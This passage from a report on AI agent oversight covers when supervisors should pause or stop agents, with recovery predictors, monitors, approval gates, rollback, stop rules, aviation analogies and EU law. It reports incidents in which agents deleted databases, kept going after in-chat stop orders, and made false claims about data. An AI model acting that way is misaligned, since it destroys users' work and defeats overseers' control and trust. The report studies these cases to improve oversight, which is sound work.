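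Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that even with what he now knew, "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the agent's statement about the lost data. He did not say he should have stopped on day 4. This is one person's view, given days after a stressful event, but it suggests he could have responded better to the agent's statement with the information he had at the time.

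Conflicting reports can also distort a timeline. Gil places the deletion on day 8 of the project and Tom's Hardware places it on day 9, although Gil's "Friday" and TechTarget's dates both put it on July 18. Gil also reports that Lemkin planned to keep using Replit, while Tom's Hardware reports that he wouldn't trust it with further projects. The one-day difference matters little here, but if a supervisor had only ten minutes to act, a similar discrepancy could make a prompt response look delayed.

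### Waits that never reach a database

A single entry in an incident database can't show whether waiting was a good policy, because it doesn't record how often supervisors waited without serious harm. Suppose supervisors notice 1,000 errors and wait each time, and agents recover from 55% of them. Of the 450 errors that remain, 449 might each take a few minutes of extra work to fix, and one might destroy a database. The incident database would contain only that one case, and it would contain the same single entry if supervisors had waited 100,000 times and only one wait had ended that badly.

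The databases also omit early interventions that worked, because a developer who stops an agent before it deletes anything has no incident to report. With successes missing for both intervening early and waiting, comparing the remaining failures wouldn't show which is safer. The shop trial is unusual in that an agent went visibly wrong, kept running and returned to normal, and it is publicly known only because the company that ran it chose to publish it.

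Better records would help with part of the problem. Wang and colleagues note that neither of their two databases records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, or whether the outcome could be undone. The number of actions would at least put an upper limit on a supervisor's chances to intervene. To identify delayed intervention, investigators would also have to ask when the person first became suspicious, which controls were within reach, and why they didn't use them. People may be reluctant to answer the last question if they could lose their jobs over it.

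Incident reports can show how large D can become and how a stop can fail, which ordinary usage records rarely show. They can't provide a value for p. The public record also doesn't establish, for any of the six cases below, that a supervisor suspected a problem, had a chance to intervene and held back in the hope that the system would recover.

| Case | What was visible | Time to act | Deliberate wait? | Did stepping in work? | What the findings support |
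|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS and Cursor, 2026 | A routine task until the deletion | About nine seconds | No | Too late to try | No time |
| OpenClaw inbox, 2026 | Deletions under way | Minutes | No, she asked at once | Only at the host computer | Failed stop |
| Replit, 2025 | Fake data and broken orders for days | Days for the project, seconds for the deletion | Continued use, but no recorded wait for recovery | Orders failed, restoring the data worked | Unenforceable limits, deletion unseen |
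| Anthropic's shop, 2025 | False claims in chat | Many hours | Not shown, staff objected | Unclear | Unexplained recovery |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 97 unread emails, then a flood of orders | 89 minutes before trading, 45 during it | No sign of one | First repair made it worse | Failure to notice, then confusion |
| Autopilot crashes, to 2023 | Obstacle ahead | Five seconds or more in 59 crashes | Cannot be determined | Mostly late or not tried | Inattention and misplaced expectations |

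## Technical countermeasures: alerts, pauses and reversible actions

A quicker supervisor could not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, and firmer orders did not stop the agent in Yue's inbox. Both supervisors needed different software around the agent. Software can also help a supervisor who is deciding whether to wait. It can improve her estimate of p, the chance that the agent recovers. It can pause the work while she thinks, or lower I, the cost of intervening, and D, the damage that the delay adds.

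### Predicting which errors will recover

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF, which predicts at the moment of an error whether the agent will fix it unaided. Its inputs are the task goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the error. The steps include the agent's reasoning, its actions, the feedback and any screenshots.

ReCoF combines a set of small classifiers, trained on past errors with known outcomes, with a general language model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Existing models convert the text and screenshots into lists of numbers, which each classifier uses to score how likely the error is to remain. GLM-5.3-Flash assesses the same steps and gives a yes-or-no prediction of whether the agent will recover.

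Finally, a logistic regression combines the classifiers' scores with the assessing model's verdict and returns a probability. In simplified form, each score has a weight of u + v if the assessing model predicts no recovery and u − v if it predicts one, with u and v learned from earlier cases. The regression also accounts for which model runs the agent.

| Agent's model | Macro-F1 | Recall for errors that don't recover | Missed per 100 such errors | False alarms per 100 warnings |
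|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 74.7% | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 64.4% | 36 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.0% | 58.9% | 41 | 29 |

Recall is the share of unrecovered errors that ReCoF identified. An F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of predictions that were right. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes, so a predictor can't score well by always guessing the more common one. Asking GLM-5.3-Flash alone gave Macro-F1 scores of 68.8%, 72.9% and 61.7%, so the classifiers added very little for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recall figures are also rough, since the published percentages imply that the test set contained only 23 unrecovered errors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18 for Kimi K2.5.

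ReCoF's predictions change the estimate of p. In the same figures, the agent recovered about 80% of the time when ReCoF predicted a recovery and about 30% of the time when it predicted none. Suppose again that an intervention takes 10 minutes and a wait takes one. A supervisor who knows only the average recovery rate of 55% should wait if the delay would add less than 10 minutes of work. That limit rises to 35 minutes if ReCoF predicts a recovery and falls to about three if it predicts none.

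These limits assume that somebody has found the error. Duan and colleagues told ReCoF which step was wrong, whereas a live supervisor has to notice the error first. They also didn't intervene in any run, so they haven't shown that acting on the predictions improves results. A miss counts the same in these scores whether the agent clicked in the wrong place or emailed the wrong person, so the supervisor still has to judge D herself.

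### When acting on a good prediction does harm

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent's run would fail, and it separated failing from successful runs very well. When the model predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's record.

On a set of questions that require several facts, MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64.0% of the time without these interventions and at most 38.5% with them. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3% in the best case and fell to 66.7% in the worst. The predictor was accurate, but interrupting some agents made them perform worse.

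Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with a simple calculation. Let f be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

f·r − (1 − f)·d,

which is positive only if f > d/(r + d). On simulated household tasks, a trial with 50 tasks put f at 89%, r at 12% and d at 56% for the model Qwen-3-8B. The threshold was therefore 82%, and intervention should have helped. On the full set of 202 tasks, the warning raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

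Teams could run the same trial before they switch on automatic corrections. For a human supervisor, the term *I* should include the chance that intervening makes a sound run fail. That chance may be smaller for her than for this system, whose warning contained no diagnosis. In the *SecondChance* experiments, too, most models barely improved until they received a repair plan.

### Why a fixed threshold is too early or too late

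Dekker and Woods explained why an automatic alarm doesn't free controllers from their double bind. A sensitive alarm goes off before anyone can tell whether the problem matters, while a less sensitive one goes off when the situation is already deteriorating. In both cases, the supervisor has to take over all the work from the machine when the alarm goes off.

Recent data on agents show the problem in numbers. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five models answer difficult research questions by searching the web, and asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 at every step. Suppose an alarm goes off when the rating is below a fixed level. On average, 62 of every 100 runs failed, and the published averages imply roughly these results:

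| When the alarm checks | Alarm level | Alarms per 100 runs | Failures caught, out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the run | Below 80 | 57 | 38 |
| Halfway through the run | Below 90 | 93 | 60 |
| At the end | Below 80 | 30 | 29 |
| At the end | Below 90 | 54 | 47 |

Halfway through a run, the higher level catches nearly every failure, but only because the alarm goes off in nearly every run. The lower level misses 24 failures and still produces about 18 false alarms. The alarm is much more reliable at the end of the run, after the agent has finished.

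Early ratings were poor guides partly because agents often changed direction. On one set of questions, they did so at least once in 87% of runs, so an early doubt often concerned a line of search that the agent later dropped. The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through, their average rating was 77, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

A late alarm does little harm in web research. Searching changes nothing outside the run, so D is small, and restarting finished runs with low ratings worked better than interrupting agents partway. The halfway ratings were more informative in command-line tasks, where an agent's actions change files. Li and colleagues measured the chance that a failed run has a lower rating than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. It was 66% to 78% for the three models they tested on command-line tasks, and no more than 60% on average in web research. The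 ratings are therefore somewhat more informative where waiting is more dangerous, but still far from dependable.

### Reporting difficulty continuously

Dekker and Woods proposed that the machine continuously report how much difficulty it is having with the task, instead of sounding a single alarm. It would show when and why the difficulty was increasing, and the supervisor could ask about the problem before deciding whether to take over. This would give her some warning and understanding before she had to act. They recommended this but didn't test it.

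Several recent agent systems do part of this:

- In *PILOT in the Loop* (2026), a working agent can report progress, an intermediate result or a risk and carry on, or ask a question and pause for the answer. This is the closest match, but the supervisor is another AI system and the working agent decides what is worth reporting.
- *LEASH* (2026) uses a weaker model to estimate uncertainty at every step of a stronger one. It then applies a fixed threshold. Above it, the system discards the pending action and prompts the agent to reconsider, up to six times per task.
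- OrchVis, which *Atlas* (2026) describes in its review of oversight tools, lists the goals of a team of agents and tracks progress towards each.

Meta has tried automatic correction on a much larger scale. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that regularly checks the records of the company's coding agents for ignored instructions, loops and repeated tool failures. When it finds one, it adds guidance to the agent's record. In a 15-day live trial, the system ran on half of the traffic. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session in that half than in the other, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

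The system also had a recovery rate of 91% in conversations where it intervened once. This figure is less informative than the trial because another language model judged recovery from the next 15 steps, and nobody counted how many of the agents would have recovered anyway. As *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out, the figure also doesn't show whether the whole task succeeded. Nanda and colleagues noticed that some guidance arrived after the agent had already corrected itself. The agent had ignored the guidance in 37% of the failed recoveries they examined.

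Wink can shorten a wait, especially when an agent is stuck in a loop, but users don't see its corrections. An engineer may therefore not realize that the agent needed help several times during a run that looked smooth, and may trust the agent too much.

A more basic weakness of continuously reporting difficulty is that it misses errors the agent makes without difficulty. In the database example, the agent easily found an address, wrote a script and passed its own checks, so reports of its difficulty would have reassured the supervisor at every step. A note that it had found two configuration files and chosen the test one would have exposed the error. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a related test for monitors, which must find important choices that the user was never shown and point to the evidence for them.

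Monitoring also depends on good records, and the nonprofit Partnership on AI says current agent frameworks don't consistently produce the ones organisations need.

### Limits and automatic halts

A limit on steps or time ends the wait even if the supervisor still hopes the system will correct itself. In the earlier calculation, waiting no longer saved anything after five steps. If the limit is set in advance, the supervisor doesn't have to decide at each step whether to keep waiting.

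Many organisations already keep agent runs short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in regular or pilot use between July and October 2025. Of the 60 who answered a question about run length, 68% said their agent ran for at most ten steps before human intervention, and 47% said fewer than five. In interviews, teams said they limited steps because problems were complex, plans were unpredictable and responses had to be timely.

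The survey doesn't show that the limits improved reliability, since nobody compared the same systems with and without them. Pan and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and agents have become much more capable since the survey. The survey does suggest that many systems have time for a pause, because 66% of the builders who answered could tolerate response times of minutes or longer.

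Step limits fail when a single step does the damage. The PocketOS deletion took one command, and a ten-step budget would have allowed it. Conversely, an agent that has read 40 web pages may have done no harm. So a halt should depend on what the agent is about to do as well as how long it has been running.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) recommends automated monitoring that can stop an agent or call in a person. The strength of the monitoring should depend on the stakes, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent can do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. It counts work in an isolated test environment as reversible.

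Under this approach, the developer's agent could write its script and settings freely but would have to stop before emailing the managers or ordering stock. This matches the basic rule that when D is large, people should wait only if they are nearly certain. But the approach is a proposal, and it relies on someone classifying actions correctly. Classifying the PocketOS agent's actions by the stated purpose of its access token would have missed the danger.

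A pause gives the supervisor time to find out what is wrong, but the agent can't correct itself while paused.

### Will people read what they approve?

One objection to approval gates is that people stop reading the requests, as many of Claude Code's users and testers seem to have done. The air traffic controllers objected to hearing about every manoeuvre for the same reason. One said "I couldn't care less!" when imagining the stream of messages during a busy spell.

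*LHAW* (2026) lists three drawbacks of an agent's questions: they interrupt the person, delay the work, and reduce trust if there are too many. An agent should ask only when the benefit of an answer is likely to outweigh these drawbacks. By this standard, asking a person to approve every file edit is wasteful, but asking them to approve a payment may be justified.

A measure called READY shows what is at stake if reviewers stop paying attention. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, ask how many cases people must review for the agent and its reviewers together to reach a required reliability. If the system accepts a share c of cases without review, a share a of these are correct, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, overall reliability is

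c·a + (1 − c)·h.

Suppose the system accepts the agent's answer in 70% of cases, and 80% of those answers are correct. It sends the remaining, harder cases to reviewers, and the agent is right in only half of these. Careful reviewers who get 90% of the harder cases right raise overall accuracy to 83%. Reviewers who approve everything leave it at 71%, the same as the agent's accuracy without review, although the organisation has paid for reviewing 30% of the cases.

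The choice of cases for human review also matters. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, using each agent's stated confidence to choose which cases went to a person. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly and Sonnet 5 72.5%. Yet to reach a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. An agent that is better at flagging its own doubtful answers therefore needs less supervision.

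READY can use an assumed value for h instead of measuring how reviewers perform, and in this test the review came after the agent had finished. The test therefore measures how much work the gates create, but not whether tired reviewers catch errors or whether an earlier pause would have limited the damage.

So the objection is strong against frequent, trivial approvals but weaker against rare, important ones. Claude Code users rejected proposed plans far more often than individual requests, which suggests that people exercise judgment when they have something substantial to judge. But plans may contain more to object to than single commands, so this doesn't prove that fewer approval requests would make people more careful.

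### Making it easier to step in

The measures so far help the supervisor decide when to act. Others make her decision less costly, whichever way it goes. Take the case from the basic rule in which waiting and intervening came out equal, with p = 0.55, a one-minute wait, and 10 minutes each for I and D:

| Change | I | D | Average cost of intervening now | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
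|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| Easier intervention | 2 | 10 | 2 | 6.4 | Intervene |
| Less damage from delay | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6.4 | Wait |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | Intervene |

Making the agent quicker to correct gives supervisors a reason to step in sooner, while limiting the damage it can do gives them a reason to wait. Either improvement reduces the loss from whichever choice is better.

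A pause that keeps the agent's work lowers I, because the supervisor can look into a doubt without having to restart the run if the doubt proves unfounded. Partial correction also lowers I, because she can change one setting and leave the rest. Herrmann says an intervention should be temporary, with the automation resuming after a set time or event, so that nobody forgets to switch it back on. Automatic resumption suits a parking car better than an agent with a suspected error, which shouldn't resume until someone has resolved the doubt. Herrmann's plant operator, who ignored a warning about a pump, could lower D by keeping a spare pump ready.

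Checkpoints are saved copies of the agent's state and files. If the developer had one from just before the agent opened the wrong file, she could restore it and discard the script, the checks and the settings together. This lowers both I and D, as long as the checkpoint covers everything that went wrong and she knows how far back to go.

Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't remove the cause of the fault, and Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that the agent would have repeated the fault in most of the failed runs they studied. So the developer should tell the agent which file to use before she lets it continue. Vasudev and colleagues tested something close to undoing an action without such guidance, and it never improved results on questions that needed several facts.

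### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores only what the supervisor controls. It can't make managers forget a false report, and it can't recover a payment or a place on a waitlist unless the other party cooperates.

Ordinary software attaches a unique key to each request so that, if a restart causes the request to be sent again, the receiving system can ignore the second copy. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that this protection can fail with agents. A restored agent writes the request again and may word it differently, so a key calculated from the new text may not match the original. They also note that frameworks often keep no record of which outside actions have already gone through.

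Delaying the outside effect is safer. With staged changes, the agent prepares an action and the system carries it out later or after a check. If the midnight job had queued the report and the stock orders until eight in the morning, the jump in D would have come eight hours later. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed work in a similar way. One team's agent writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system, and other teams test an agent's changes in isolation before applying them.

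Staging protects only the routes it covers. Railway's 48-hour delay, for example, didn't apply to the route the PocketOS agent took. Staging also helps only if someone uses the extra time. If the queue runs automatically in the morning and the supervisor hasn't checked it, the same actions happen a few hours later.

### A stop outside the conversation

Yue typed her orders into the conversation with her agent, where they were only more text for the model to process. A reliable stop has to act on the program that runs the agent, for example by ending the process or revoking the agent's access to email. The agent then cannot overlook the order or finish its current batch first. *PILOT in the Loop* separates a "steer" command, which queues guidance for the agent to read, from an "abort" command, which interrupts the agent.

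Whoever is supervising should have such a control within reach, which Yue did not. Even a perfect stop only prevents further actions. It doesn't recall a sent email, and it may leave a job half done, with a new database in use and the old one already switched off.

The supervisor must also be able to see that a run has stopped. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by a team of agents and found that a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent in 26 of them. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A person who received that answer would have had good reason to think the work was finished.

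## Organisational and legal countermeasures: stop rules, authority and workload

Yue knew it was up to her to stop the agent in her inbox, but a supervisor in a company may not know whether she has the right to stop an agent, how sure she has to be, or how her manager will react if the agent turns out to have been doing nothing wrong. She may also have nine other agents to watch. If nobody has settled this beforehand, she has to work it out while the agent keeps going, and waiting is the easiest option.

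### What a supervisor needs before she can act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for human oversight that came out of a seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. It lists five factors that determine whether a person can intervene. The table applies them to an agent at work.

| Condition | Meaning | What the organisation should settle |
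|---|---|---|
| Authority | She has the permission and the access to act | Who may pause the agent, and who may end the run |
| Skill | She knows enough to carry out the intervention | Who can check this kind of work without the agent's help |
| Willingness | She feels responsible and isn't too tolerant of risk | What happens to her if the stop was needless |
| Situation awareness | She understands what is going on | What she sees, and how many agents she watches |
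| Coordination | People who share the job know who does what | Who decides when two supervisors disagree |

Delayed intervention is mostly a matter of willingness, because a supervisor who lacks authority isn't choosing to wait.

Coordination can fail even when every role is filled. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to AI used in hiring, and by writing down the roles they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. A second sign-off carries the same risk if both people assume the other has checked. The framework helped people find gaps like this in four case studies, but Gaube and colleagues didn't measure whether it made anyone intervene sooner.

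Monitoring can be described as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify acting. The amount of evidence required should depend on the intervention. Suspicion could be enough for a pause, which the supervisor can easily reverse, while discarding a day's work should require proof of an error. A supervisor who believes she needs proof for both will wait too long before pausing.

### After a needless stop

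Suppose an agent has a 55% chance of recovering on its own. Intervening now takes 10 minutes. Waiting to see whether it recovers takes one minute, but if it doesn't, the supervisor must still intervene, and the delay adds 30 minutes of work. Waiting therefore takes 19 minutes on average, so by the basic rule she should intervene now. Now suppose she expects a reprimand for stopping the agent early, and would give up 20 minutes of her time to avoid it. For her, intervening is then as bad as losing 30 minutes, while waiting is still as bad as losing 19. She waits, and the organisation loses an average of nine minutes.

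Reprimanding a supervisor for stopping an agent is also hard to justify, since nobody can find out whether the agent would have recovered. A manager can only judge whether the supervisor had reason for doubt at the time. If most of a team's stops prove needless, the manager should change the rule that triggers them instead of blaming the people who followed it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that whoever oversees an agent shouldn't benefit when its output is approved, and that organisations drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, reports that Amazon set its engineers a target for using the company's AI coding tool, and that a few weeks later the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Such a target gives people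 a reason to let an agent finish, although this sequence of events doesn't show that the target contributed to the outage.

### How many agents one person can watch

Suppose that each agent raises one alert an hour at random times, and that an alert takes the supervisor five minutes on average. If alerts take up a share ρ of her time and each takes m minutes, a standard result from queueing theory puts the average wait before she can look at an alert at

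m × ρ / (1 − ρ).

| Agents | Share of her time | Average wait for attention (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 75% | 15 |
| 11 | 92% | 55 |

With nine agents, the supervisor is free a quarter of the time, but the average alert waits 15 minutes. If errors typically become expensive after 10 minutes, nine agents are too many. The formula assumes that alerts are independent and that handling times vary widely. Yan and colleagues found that errors in agent records come in clusters, which would make the waits longer.

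This supervisor hasn't responded because she hasn't seen the alert yet, not because she is holding back. But a long queue may also encourage deliberate waiting, since someone with four alerts open has good reason to hope that one of them resolves itself. An organisation can set its own limit based on how many alerts its agents raise and how long people take to handle them. It can also have agents pause when they raise an alert, so that a long queue reduces output instead of letting errors spread.

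Attention also declines over a working day. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. They also want supervisors to do the underlying task unaided regularly, so that they can still recognise a bad result. Another proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output. If a supervisor misses one, the organisation can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her.

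These measures have the advantage of not depending on supervisors noticing that they are tired. But the evidence for them is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues drew them from research on automation and human-computer interaction, added a few of their own, and didn't test the full set on people supervising agents.

### A sample stop rule

The following rule is an illustration, with invented names and numbers. It covers an agent that updates customer records.

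| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent changes addresses and phone numbers in a holding copy of the customer database. The changes go live at 5 p.m. |
| Immediate pause | The system pauses the agent if it tries to delete a record, edit any other field, contact a customer, or change more than 500 records in a day. |
| Time limit for waiting | Anyone on the team who suspects a wrong change presses "Doubt". The agent may continue for two minutes or 10 more records, whichever comes first. The system then pauses it, unless the person has recorded evidence that the error is gone. |
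| Decision-maker | Priya Shah, the records manager, decides whether to correct, restart or end the run. If she doesn't reply within 10 minutes, Tom Reyes decides. Until one of them does, the agent stays paused and no changes go live. |
| Restart condition | Somebody has found the cause, put every affected record right, and checked 60 new changes from a test run without finding an error. A colleague with no output target for this work confirms it. |
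| Needless pauses | A pause never counts against the person who made it. The team reviews the triggers every month. |

The rule allows some waiting because agents correct themselves and the changes aren't live yet. It needs two limits because a fast agent would reach 10 records in seconds, while a stuck one might never reach 10.

The number of checks matters too. If one change in 20 were still wrong, a random sample of 20 changes would contain no errors 36% of the time, and the agent would restart with its fault intact. With a sample of 60, that would happen less than 5% of the time.

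Toyota's car plants have long used a similar two-stage design. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point.

### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines have had explicit stop rules for decades. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, too fast, off its path or not set up for landing by a certain height. The crew should then go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again.

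Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, found that crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Between 3.5% and 4% of all approaches are unstable, so out of 1,000 approaches, roughly 37 should end in a go-around for this reason, but only about one does.

To find out why, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. If a pilot had recently both gone around and continued an unstable approach, the researchers randomly chose which event the pilot would describe. The first four rows of the table show average ratings on a scale of 1 to 6.

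| Pilots' answers | Described a go-around | Described continuing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| The company would support a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Confident of flying a go-around well | 5.29 | 5.34 |
| We shouldn't have made that decision | 1.43 | 4.15 |
| Company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |

Fear of punishment can't explain much of why pilots continue an approach instead of going around. Hardly any pilots said their company reprimanded go-arounds, and those who continued expected almost as much support as those who went around. The two groups differed greatly in how risky the approach seemed to them. Pilots who continued thought they could manage it, though many later regretted the decision.

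Part of that difference was real, because the go-arounds more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a contaminated runway. Random assignment determined which event a pilot described, but not how dangerous it had been. The pilots also knew how each approach had ended, and a safe landing may have made them remember the risk as smaller.

Speaking up also seems to matter. The pilot recalled somebody prompting the crew to go around in 56% of the go-around accounts, but in only 13% of the others. Blajev and Curtis recommend that a crew member make calls at fixed heights whatever the situation. If pilots speak only when something is wrong, silence can mean that all is well, that nobody noticed the problem, or that the junior pilot didn't dare to mention it.

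### No-fault policies and their limits

In *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (August 2026), the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) warned that more crews were continuing unstable approaches to landing. It wants airlines to promise never to penalise crews for a go-around. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) also calls for a no-fault policy. The pilots' answers suggest that such a policy is worth having but wouldn't achieve much alone, since most already expected their company's support.

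The CAA also treats going around as the normal response, which a crew does not have to justify. A captain who continues should be able to point to a specific hazard that makes going around riskier than continuing. Busy airspace or a tight schedule is normally not enough. Under a similar rule, the developer in the database example would only have to show that the trigger had occurred, not that her agent would have failed to correct itself.

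According to the CAA, continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event, such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely. Some of that increase may come from whatever made the approach unstable, such as a strong wind, in which case going around wouldn't remove all of it. Most of these approaches still end uneventfully, and crews and airlines can take each safe landing as evidence that the margin was acceptable. Supervisors who have seen an agent recover many times can similarly conclude that waiting is acceptable.

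Managers may not notice low compliance either. Blajev and Curtis asked 128 airline managers about compliance. The 34 who estimated the industry's rate put it at 20% on average, about seven times the true figure. Those who estimated their own company's rate put it at 34% on average. The sample is small. Managers who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so awareness in the industry may be even lower.

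A few airlines told the researchers off the record that their crews comply nearly every time, so low compliance may not be inevitable. The report recommends that airlines set targets and follow up every continued approach without punishing the crew. ICAO's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a presentation on the same research, describes one airline that did this from June 2013 to May 2015 but gives no figures on whether compliance improved.

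More go-arounds would also create risks. Crews reported that one go-around in 10 had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. Air Canada's *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)* describes the go-around as by far the most fatal phase of flight in normalised figures. Blajev and Curtis therefore want crews to go around only when continuing is riskier.

Pausing a software agent is usually much safer than a go-around, so organisations can set a more sensitive trigger than airlines can. The trigger is harder to define, though, because whether an agent has misunderstood its task is a matter of opinion, whereas an aircraft's speed and height are easy to measure. The sample rule therefore uses things a computer can count, such as fields, records and minutes, and leaves everything else to the "Doubt" button.

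The airline evidence is also the main reason the sample rule pauses the agent automatically. A go-around policy depends on the judgment of pilots who think they can manage the situation. If the rule had told the supervisor to pause the agent herself after two minutes, she might well have let it run for another two minutes.

Airlines can also combine patience with a firm limit. ICAO presents a scheme in which the aircraft *should* be ready for landing at 1,000 feet and stable at 500 feet, but *must* be stable at 300 feet or go around. The first two heights give the crew time to correct a deviation. The CAA similarly asks airlines to define which brief deviations are acceptable and which require a go-around, and to keep checking after the aircraft passes the set height.

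### What AI companies publish

AI companies' public statements are mostly about the controls they give customers. Passi and Singh report that when OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control". The agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and users could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop a task at any time. The announcement describes what users can do, but not who must intervene or by when.

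Mitchell and colleagues also examined guidance from companies that sell or host agents. Anthropic emphasises instructions that users give at the start and check-ins that the agent initiates. Salesforce and Amazon Web Services describe roles for people in the process, but not how their attention changes over a long session.

What a published policy allows and what people actually do can differ widely. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, every tester could refuse, but few did. The test works much like a drill and is more informative than a statement that users can refuse. But it doesn't show how a company's own staff would respond or whether they would know whom to call.

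Huang cites an index of 30 leading agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety evaluations. A company may run evaluations or drills without publishing them, so outsiders can't conclude much from the lack of published results. Huang also cites a figure that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a responsible person. In organisations that can't, a stop rule with a named decision-maker can't work.

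Research does little to fill the gap. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks.

### Measuring the delay

Organisations could measure how long their supervisors wait by recording when a supervisor first suspects a problem and when they first act. In the sample rule, pressing "Doubt" records the time of the suspicion, and the first question, correction or pause records the time of the action.

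Calculations of intervention delay have to include cases in which the supervisor never intervened. Suppose supervisors press "Doubt" 100 times. In 40 cases they intervene, typically after one minute, and in the other 60 they wait until the agent recovers or the system pauses it. An average over the 40 would leave out most of the waiting. It would be better to report how many of the 100 cases were still unresolved, without intervention, after 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes.

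Existing measurements come close, but they don't start from the moment a supervisor becomes concerned. Airlines' flight data show whether an aircraft was unstable at a given height and whether it landed, but not when the crew became concerned. Luthra and colleagues timed the X-ray scientist's requests from the decision onwards. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking how long people take to review an agent's work. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or don't get longer as the work becomes more complex, reviewers may be paying less attention.

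They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer measures. A supervisor who knows that her delays count against her can wait to press "Doubt" until she is ready to act, which reduces her recorded delay to zero. Planted errors provide a check, because the organisation knows when each one appeared. They should go only into the holding copy, so that a missed one never reaches a customer.

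### Article 14 and Singapore's framework

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, disregard or override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that only updates addresses would probably not qualify.

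Article 14 gives the overseer the power to stop the system but doesn't oblige her to use it by any particular time, so its requirements may be met even if she suspects an error and waits ten minutes. Article 26 comes closer to a duty to intervene. It requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if they have reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The duty to suspend falls on the organisation, and it offers little help to a supervisor deciding whether to give an agent another two minutes to correct itself.

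The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for most of these obligations. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Huang objects that Article 14 doesn't specify at what level people must oversee a system. A user might approve 47 reasonable operations one by one without ever approving their combined effect. The sample rule's limit of 500 records a day is a crude safeguard against this, because it applies to the total even when no single change looks wrong.

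*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that agents taking irreversible actions need confirmation prompts, ways to undo actions where possible, and limits that the organisation can adjust. While one action waits for a decision, the agent should carry on with any work that doesn't depend on it. That would make pauses less disruptive, so supervisors might be less reluctant to use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful that emergency stops and rollbacks will work, and points out that close oversight can cancel out the benefit of letting an agent work by itself.

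Legal duties can also fall on the wrong person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the concern that an overseer may become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she couldn't realistically have prevented. Passi and Singh recommend making people responsible for oversight only if they have the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. By that standard, the supervisor with eleven agents and a 55-minute queue shouldn't be held responsible for a missed alert.

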